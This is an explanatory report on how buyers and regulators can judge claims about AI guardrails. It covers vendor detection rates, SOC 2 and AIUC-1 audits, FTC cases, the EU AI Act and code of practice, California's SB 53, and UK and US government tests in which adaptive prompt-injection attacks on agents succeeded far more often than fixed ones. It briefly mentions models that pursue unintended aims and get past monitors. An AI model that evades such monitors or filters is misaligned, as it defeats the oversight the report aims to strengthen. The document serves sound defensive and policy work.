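A vendor that publishes a 33% block rate may lose sales to one that publishes ten passed tests, because many buyers lack the expertise to recognise that the block rate is more informative. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* describes a market of hundreds of products whose makers routinely claim to detect 95% to 98% of attacks or more. Mindgard sells attack testing, so it benefits when buyers doubt these claims.

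According to Mindgard, buyers typically judge a product by the vendor's benchmarks, public benchmarks and their own attempts to get past it. These attempts can be less independent than they seem, because many customers cannot write realistic attacks and ask the vendor how to test the product. Others use well-known phrases from the internet, which are also common in the public collections that vendors use to train and test filters.

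If a filter blocks 99% of well-known attack phrases, a buyer who tries 20 of them has about an 82% chance of seeing it block them all. This result confirms that the vendor has connected the filter and that it recognises well-known attacks. But the chance is the same whether the filter stops 90% of unfamiliar attacks or only 10%, so the trial can't help the buyer choose between a strong filter and a weak one.

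Mindgard compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars performed better in official tests than on the road. The comparison is somewhat unfair to vendors, because Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to detect tests, whereas a filter can become fitted to a benchmark without anyone intending to cheat. Mindgard also reports that it has yet to see a filter that its adaptive techniques could not get past, but it gives no figures or methods. Its claim is therefore weaker evidence than the study by Nasr and colleagues, though the findings agree.

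### What a SOC 2 report covers

Buyers who cannot test a product themselves often ask for an auditor's report. A common one in the United States is SOC 2, in which independent accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems. They use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In October 2026, the AICPA opened a consultation on updating these criteria, as Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

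In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges whether controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months.

Suppose the company with the email assistant uses a filter to check every incoming message and requires an employee to review each alert within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might read the policy and inspect the filter's settings on 30 June. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also choose 25 of the past 180 days and check that the filter was running and that someone reviewed the alerts. If the filter had been off for 18 of the 180 days, a random sample of 25 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them.

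A Type 2 report is better evidence than a single installation check because it can show that a safeguard stayed on through updates and staff changes. But the auditor checks the company's records, and an attack that the filter missed leaves no alert to review, so a filter could miss every skilled attack for six months and still pass the audit with no exceptions.

Audits of AI companies can have the same limitation. In one set of steps, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has auditors confirm that policies for checking models exist, that senior managers have approved them, and that relevant staff have been trained. A company could pass all of these checks and still have a weak safeguard. An auditor may also review a report on an outside attack test, but the buyer would need to read that report to learn how hard the testers tried.

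### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 goes further than SOC 2 because it specifically requires attack testing. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched the standard in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the current requirements. Six of them call for recurring tests:

| Requirement | What the tests cover | Minimum frequency |
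|---|---|---|
| B001 | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and other hostile inputs | Quarterly |
| C010 | Harmful outputs | Every three months |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's intended scope | Every three months |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs that the company has identified | Every three months |
| D002 | False information that the model invents | Every three months |
| D004 | Unauthorised tool calls | Every three months |

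AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself. External auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls of the company seeking certification, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. BSI, for example, describes its role as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. An auditor's name beside a certificate therefore does not necessarily mean that the auditor attacked the agent.

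These requirements set a schedule but no maximum attack success rate. B001 also does not require testers to know how the defence works, revise failed attacks or measure an undefended baseline. Its example of a suitable method is "structured red-teaming", which could include all of these or none. It does call for a record of the test cases, methods and outcomes, so a certified vendor should have the information a buyer needs. For cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, documents may be enough, because the requirements call for a company to "implement or document" guardrails.

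#### Who chooses the scope and who profits

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* calls a certificate useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, but raises concerns. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. Auditors compete for repeat business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

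Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This is a fair point about agents that AIUC insures, but it is less reassuring to customers of a vendor that bought only the certificate. The incentive also depends on what the insurance covers and how much of each loss AIUC bears.

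AIUC discloses its commercial interest and is more cautious about certificates than many sales pages. It writes that certification usually shows conformity with set criteria and does not guarantee safety. A vendor's certificate cannot show that a customer has configured the product properly, so AIUC recommends that financial institutions assess the system they will actually use.

In AIUC's example, a company wants to prevent an agent from making unauthorised refunds. The company first shows that it has restricted the agent's tools, capped its transactions and logged its calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The company's file records the standard for passing, the problems the tester found and the result of a retest. This file would contain evidence that the safeguards were installed and evidence of how well they worked, though a tester who tried only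 forbidden actions could still miss a permitted refund for the wrong amount.

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC began offering SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. They describe the combination as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It could show that a company kept its controls running and that testers attacked its agent, but buyers would still have to ask whether the testers adapted their attacks.

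### When advertising goes beyond the evidence

US law restricts what companies can say about their products, whether or not they hold a certificate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against two companies whose AI products allegedly did not perform as advertised. Neither product was meant to protect AI systems from attack, but the FTC's reasoning could apply to products that are.

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners that screen people for weapons. Its customers included over 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and have fewer false alarms than metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

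The proposed settlement bans Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, its tests or their results. It also lets certain schools cancel their contracts. The BBC reported that Evolv had falsely claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology.

Workado claimed its tool could tell AI-generated text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. Its accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text was about 53%, close to chance. Even if the 98% figure was right for academic writing, it did not support a claim about all types of text.

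The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The version the FTC published for comment also required Workado to describe this evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about testing and training.

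Both companies settled, so no court tried the allegations. The cases concern performance claims that the evidence allegedly contradicted or failed to support. They leave open whether a vendor may advertise that it "covers all ten risks" when it has a feature for each risk but little evidence that the features work.

### One vendor sentence, taken apart

A vendor might write in a sales brochure, "Covers 10 of 10 risks, 99% detection, zero successful attacks in independent testing." Each part could be true, and each supports a different claim.

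| Phrase | Claim it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Covers 10 of 10 risks" | The product has a feature for each risk on a list | Whether the features work, and which of the agent's actions reach them |
| "99% detection" | The filter recognises nearly all of a particular set of attacks | Which attacks, and how many false alarms |
| "Zero successful attacks" | Every attack in a particular test failed | How many there were, and whether they would have failed anyway |
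| "Independent testing" | Someone outside the company took part | Who chose the attacks, and what the testers could see and change |

"Covers 10 of 10 risks" shows at most that safeguards are present, and does not measure action coverage. "Zero successful attacks" is the only phrase that could support a claim about attackers who adapt, and only if the testers revised their attacks. Nothing in the sentence shows that the product reduces harm in use.

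"Independent" assessments can involve quite different work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes assessors who check how a developer ran its own tests from assessors who apply their own methods. The first kind of assessor could find, without trying any new attacks, that the vendor counted its results correctly.

A 99% detection rate also needs to be reconciled with a report of no successful attacks. A filter with that rate would miss about ten attacks in a test of 1,000. If none of the 1,000 succeeded, something else must have stopped those ten, probably the underlying model, which might have stopped most of the other 990 too. The test may instead have been small, since the filter would have a 37% chance of catching every one of 100 attacks. Or the two figures may come from different tests, perhaps of different versions. The vendor should be able to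 say which explanation is right.

### Questions that fill the gaps

A buyer does not need to know how to attack an AI system to ask the following questions:

1. **Which version and settings did the testers use?** The detection rate and the false-alarm rate should come from the same settings. Evolv's customers found that catching more weapons meant stopping more people with harmless items.
2. **Who chose the attacks?** If the vendor supplied them, an outside tester may only have repeated the vendor's own test.
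3. **Did the testers know how the defence worked, and could they revise their attacks?**
4. **How often did the same attacks succeed with the product switched off?** This is the undefended baseline.
5. **How many harmless inputs did it flag?** Buyers can also measure this themselves by running the filter on their own past emails or documents, which requires no skill in attacking AI systems.
6. **How many tries did the testers have for each goal?** The vendor should count revisions separately from repeats of a finished attack.
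7. **When was the test, and what has changed since?** AIUC's list of changes that may call for a new assessment includes the model, its instructions, its tools, its permissions and its memory.

Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) adds the questions of whether anyone has tested the product in the system the buyer wants to protect and how testing will continue after the purchase. For a certified agent, Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

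A useful answer might read like this invented example: "In October 2026, an outside team tested version 4.2 at its default settings. They had our technical documentation and could revise each attack 50 times. They reached 9 of 60 goals with the filter on and 41 of 60 with it off. At the same settings, the filter flagged 0.3% of a customer's ordinary emails." The filter cut the team's success rate from 68% to 15%, a reduction of about 78%. A buyer can use this answer to decide whether the product is worth its price and what other protection the company needs, even though it sounds worse than "zero successful attacks".

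### What vendors can reasonably withhold

Vendors have good reasons to withhold some details. A list of successful attacks would help attackers, and a filter's exact rules and thresholds might too. AIUC-1 also requires companies to limit the release of technical details such as system configurations and performance metrics, so a certified vendor could cite the standard as a reason not to publish its attack success rate.

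But most of the answers above would give an attacker little help. The test date, number of tries, baseline and false-alarm rate do not reveal how to get past a filter. A vendor can publish these and show the attacks and detailed settings to serious buyers under a confidentiality agreement. The AIUC-1 requirement concerns public release, so it does not prevent such confidential sharing. Secrecy also offers only limited protection, as Nasr and colleagues found with MELON.

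Cost is a stronger objection. A student team spent two semesters on Prediction Guard's test and still produced only three attacks for some of the risks. A small vendor cannot pay skilled attackers for months before every release, let alone repeat the work for each customer. If buyers demand that much evidence, they may be left with only large suppliers, whose products are not necessarily better.

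Customers can share some of the cost of testing. AIUC suggests pooled assurance for providers, alongside each institution's assessment of its own system. One thorough adaptive test of a widely used product could serve many buyers, who would then check their own installations and measure false alarms on their own data. A vendor that can't yet afford such a test can accurately describe what it has done: "We have tested that the filter is connected and blocks a public set of attacks, but nobody has yet tried to defeat it."

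## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

A law can require a vendor to give a regulator information that the vendor could refuse to give a buyer. How much this helps depends on the law's wording. A developer can meet some requirements with documents, such as a written safety policy. Others require proof that a safeguard is installed, test results against known attacks, or tests by attackers who adapt to the defence.

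Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California's SB 53 differ widely in the evidence they require. Only the code expressly requires developers to assess their safeguards under attack, and none of the three sets a maximum attack success rate.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A company's email assistant would usually fall outside both. The recruiter's system in David C's example, which a job applicant attacks by hiding a line in a CV, would probably count as high-risk.

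No developer has to comply with Article 15 yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the article will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards to work from before the requirements take effect.

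The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with faults and attacks separately. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. An integration suite can provide much of the evidence for this resilience. For example, if a test crashes the safeguard and the system then refuses every action, the fail-safe plan has worked.

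Article 15 also requires systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they work or what they produce. Resilience is an outcome, and a test suite that sends a filter one known bad string cannot establish it. But the article also requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to certain attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits that description, although the article does not name it. A developer could present a filter as its measure for detecting such inputs, and a passing suite as proof that the filter runs. A regulator could reply that the filter does little for resilience if it misses reworded attacks. Article 15 does not specify which kind of test would settle this.

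Article 15 requires developers to declare accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but not attack success rates. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested, again without specifying the kind of test. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. If these are fixed sets of attacks, they will have the same weaknesses as other static benchmarks.

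Companies often turn legal text into checklists, which can weaken it further. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, offers yes-or-no compliance checks. One is whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A developer could tick this box even if its system failed the test. The checklist has no legal force, but a busy compliance team might not look much further. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions before the delay.

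### The EU's code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks for much stronger evidence. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. The chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its chairs write in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

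The chapter covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so it is more relevant to jailbreaks than to an injected instruction that makes an assistant forward someone's email. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers over these models, including the power to order a recall, on 2 August 2026.

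Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example from jailbreaking. Appendix 3.3 then requires developers to assess how effective the safeguards are under that pressure, taking three things into account:

- how far the safeguards "work as planned"
- how far anyone can get around them, switch them off or subvert them, or already has
- how likely their effectiveness is to change

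A passing integration suite would be good evidence on the first point, and almost none on the second.

The code is less clear about whether testers must adapt their attacks. Appendix 3.3 does not expressly require testers to revise attacks that fail. It does call for "at least state-of-the-art techniques", and the code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Testers must also match the relevant attackers' ability to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. It would be hard to argue that a fixed collection of old jailbreaks meets those terms, since Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and broke most of the 12 defences they tested.

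Several other provisions of the code resemble questions a careful buyer would ask. Developers must report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which is close to a baseline without safeguards. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Developers must also describe the limitations of their safeguards and the conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

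The code leaves each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

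Between full assessments, developers can use lighter automated tests that do not have to meet the standards in the appendix. An integration suite or a static benchmark would be a suitable way to detect that something has changed.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

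A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. As enacted, the law requires that this document "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects, including how it applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess whether they work. The developer decides what the approach will be.

Developers are legally required to follow their own frameworks, so the promises they make there are enforceable. If a developer promises only that staff will confirm before each release that every safeguard is connected and responds to test inputs, a passing integration suite would be enough. A developer that promises an adaptive test by an outside team has to arrange one or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the law may give cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

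Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Readers would learn that outsiders took part, but not necessarily what they could see or how long they had. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented installation tests as proof that its safeguards stop determined attackers could break that rule even if every test had passed.

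The following table gives the weakest evidence that could arguably satisfy each requirement. A strict regulator might demand more.

| Requirement | Operative words | Weakest evidence that might do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, on faults | "as resilient as possible" | Proof of installation, including a crash test |
| Article 15, on attacks | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" | Tests on known attacks, unless standards ask for more |
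| EU code, Appendix 3.3, first point | "work as planned" | Proof of installation |
| EU code, Measure 5.1 | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Tests on known attacks, or adaptive tests if "state-of-the-art" has its ordinary meaning |
| EU code, public reporting | "a summarised version" | Documents |
| SB 53, safety framework | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" | Documents |

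### The UK's principles for evaluating safeguards

Government technical bodies have given more detailed advice than the legislators, though nobody has to follow it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and their safeguards for the British government. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally with the attackers they should stop and any assumptions.
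2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

The first step matters most for distinguishing installation tests from evidence of effectiveness. A developer that has written "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model" cannot easily support that claim with a test showing that a filter is connected. The written claim also gives outsiders something specific to dispute.

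AISI accepts several kinds of evidence in the third step, including attacks by skilled testers, automated robustness tests and static tests on existing datasets, so a developer could complete all five steps with rather weak evidence. To limit this, AISI recommends that third parties gather evidence themselves or assess the developer's evidence, and asks developers to share the final justification with outside reviewers.

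UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The example includes an estimate of how much effort attackers need to evade the safeguards. This is useful to a regulator because nearly every defence that recognises attacks has been broken, and a safeguard that adds six weeks to an attacker's work offers more protection than one that adds ten minutes.

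### The US exercise of January 2025 and what followed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2025, it published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, one of the first government measurements of how much adapting attacks matters. The tests used *AgentDojo* and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injected instructions.

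CAISI's staff worked with testers from the UK institute to develop new attacks on a random selection of tasks in the simulated office. They then tried these attacks on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Testing on held-back tasks showed that the new attack did not depend on the details of the tasks used to write it. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and Slack environments.

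The exercise tested only the model's own resistance, not a separate safeguard, and the model is now long out of date, so the 81% is no guide to current products. The comparison with the 11% is still useful, because a regulator who had seen only that figure would have thought the system far stronger than it was, even though the figure was accurate.

CAISI also tested repeated attempts at five of the attacker's goals, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom demand. The success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some goals must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal, because occasionally stealing a user's files can matter more than frequently sending a harmless email.

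About a year later, CAISI helped to analyse the contest that He and Zharmagambetov reported, in which participants successfully attacked all 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more secure, so a regulator cannot use general ability as a proxy for resistance to attack. It also reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A regulator could therefore collect attacks that worked on the most robust model and try them on all the others as a minimum test that takes little effort.

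CAISI has not turned these lessons into requirements. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked for public comments on agent security to inform voluntary guidelines. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy's shared vocabulary will make test reports easier to compare, but a vendor could map a product to it as easily as to the OWASP list, without testing anything.

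Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have issued advice on agents that misbehave unprompted. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including validating and securing the monitors that watch for unexpected activity. The title follows a September 2026 order that changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). NIST's centre appears in the document as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably CAISI under a new name.

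The document defines a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent's actions, so a successful prompt injection would not count, even if it caused the same damage. But an agent that leaks a database on its own may have got past the same weak monitor as one that leaks it for an attacker. A developer that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss some of the evidence about its safeguards.

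### When the developer holds the evidence

The developer knows which tests it ran, which it stopped early and which results it left out, but a regulator or other outsider sees only the results the developer chose to report. Good wording alone cannot solve this problem, because each reported result can be accurate while the selection is misleading.

METR, an independent evaluation group, described a case of this in October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. The attacker would be the model itself, and one of the safeguards is monitoring its actions.

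The EU code gives the AI Office more than the public sees. Developers must send it their full safety framework and all the relevant test results, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. They also have to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. Random samples are a good idea because the developer cannot pick the flattering ones, but five is very few. If a safeguard failed in 2% of runs, the chance that five random samples would include a failure is

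1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. The office would need about 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The code also requires developers to hand over any particular runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, but the developer is the one who decides which runs those are.

Samples also cannot reveal attacks that nobody tried. To find those, a regulator has to attack the system or have someone else do it.

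### Should regulators require adaptive tests?

Supporters of a mandate can point out that fixed attacks underestimated the danger in CAISI's exercise, in the study by Nasr and colleagues and in several of Ma and colleagues' tests. Real attackers can revise what they send, and a law that accepts fixed attacks as sufficient evidence would reward developers for blocking those attacks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, grants that outside testers with different methods can offer a fresh view of whether a developer's safety conclusions are sound.

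There are four main objections, and some have better answers than others.

#### No agreed standard of attacker strength

A requirement that a safeguard withstand adaptive attack means little unless it specifies the attacker. Standard-setters have struggled with this for years. In 2024, Abbate and Lekas wrote for a software trade association that a NIST draft acknowledged several challenges, including immature methods for evaluating safeguards and the difficulty of profiling malicious actors.

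For model theft, the EU code describes an outside attacking group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. It has no equally specific description of people who try to get past a model's safeguards. A regulator could write one, giving the testers' budget, time, access and number of revisions. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would at least allow comparison between developers.

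Two teams with the same budget can still get very different results because their skill varies. Trajectory Labs had no successes and Rehberger had some, which suggests this, though their tests also differed in other ways. A regulator could reduce this variation by having each team first break a reference system with a known weakness, which is one of the conditions for an informative null result.

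A numerical pass mark would be harder to justify. According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of responses to NIST's request, researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and showing one below 0.001% takes about 300,000. Automated tests could run that many trials for ordinary faults, but skilled attackers could not write that many separate attacks. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random, and failures caused by deliberate attacks do not.

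#### Results that age quickly

Anthropic changed auto mode within about a month of reporting a test result of zero, so a certificate based on that test would soon have applied to a version that few people were using.

The usual response is periodic retesting. The EU code requires developers to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a safeguard has become much less effective. This reassessment may not include a new attack test, and a year is a long time in this field. AIUC-1 calls for quarterly tests. A sensible schedule would also depend on changes to the product, with a new adaptive test after each major change to the model, its tools or its safeguards, and an automated suite after each minor one.

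Discoveries made between tests also matter. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Requiring a working reporting channel would cost little and would keep producing evidence after official testing ends.

#### Too few skilled testers

The EU code's exemption for developers who cannot find qualified evaluators suggests its drafters expected a shortage. Governments compete for the same people. The chairs of the chapter on the Future of Life Institute page wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They warned that much of the talent would otherwise go to bodies like the UK institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates.

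A broad mandate would make the shortage worse. Most of the trade groups in the Technology Policy Institute's summary wanted voluntary guidance, and one, the App Association, warned that rules written for the largest companies could shut out small developers. This is a strong argument against requiring a long expert attack on every high-risk system in Europe, but a much weaker one against requiring it for the 5 to 15 companies that the code's chairs had in mind, which can afford it and whose models many other products rely on.

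Public contests can also widen the pool of testers. Gray Swan organised the contest that CAISI analysed. Dziemian (2026), of Gray Swan, writes that the UK and US institutes helped to design it, along with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But participants choose what interests them, so an unglamorous product may get little attention.

#### A test that becomes a target

Once a company must pass a test to sell its product, its developers will prepare for that test. If the official testers always use the same attacking program, developers can train their models against it. Such training can even make a model more vulnerable to an unfamiliar attack, as He and colleagues found.

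Regulators can make this harder by changing teams and methods and by keeping successful attacks confidential until the developer has fixed the weakness. They can also replace the pass mark with a required report, in which the developer discloses the details a careful buyer would ask for, such as what the testers knew and the undefended baseline. Developers then have less to aim for, but the regulator has to judge each case, which takes experts it may not have, and companies will still want their published figures to look good.

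#### What independent access would add

None of these replies works if the developer controls what the testers can do. Testers with little access may miss real weaknesses or report weaknesses that the full product would have blocked. The EU code requires developers, after release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

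This access also creates a risk, because a version with few safeguards is dangerous if it leaks. Developers can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on company premises or equipment, both of which the code allows, although evaluators who work on the developer's premises are a little less independent. The developer also publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and decides who meets them.

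For the most advanced models, the case for requiring an adaptive test with a full report is stronger than the case against it, because the cost falls on a few large companies and the AI Office would otherwise depend on evidence those companies selected. A single maximum attack success rate for every high-risk system is much harder to defend while nobody can specify how strong an attacker it refers to. The standards being prepared for Article 15 could compromise by requiring an installation check on every system, testing against a public set of attacks as a minimum, and an adaptive test where a successful attack could do serious harm.
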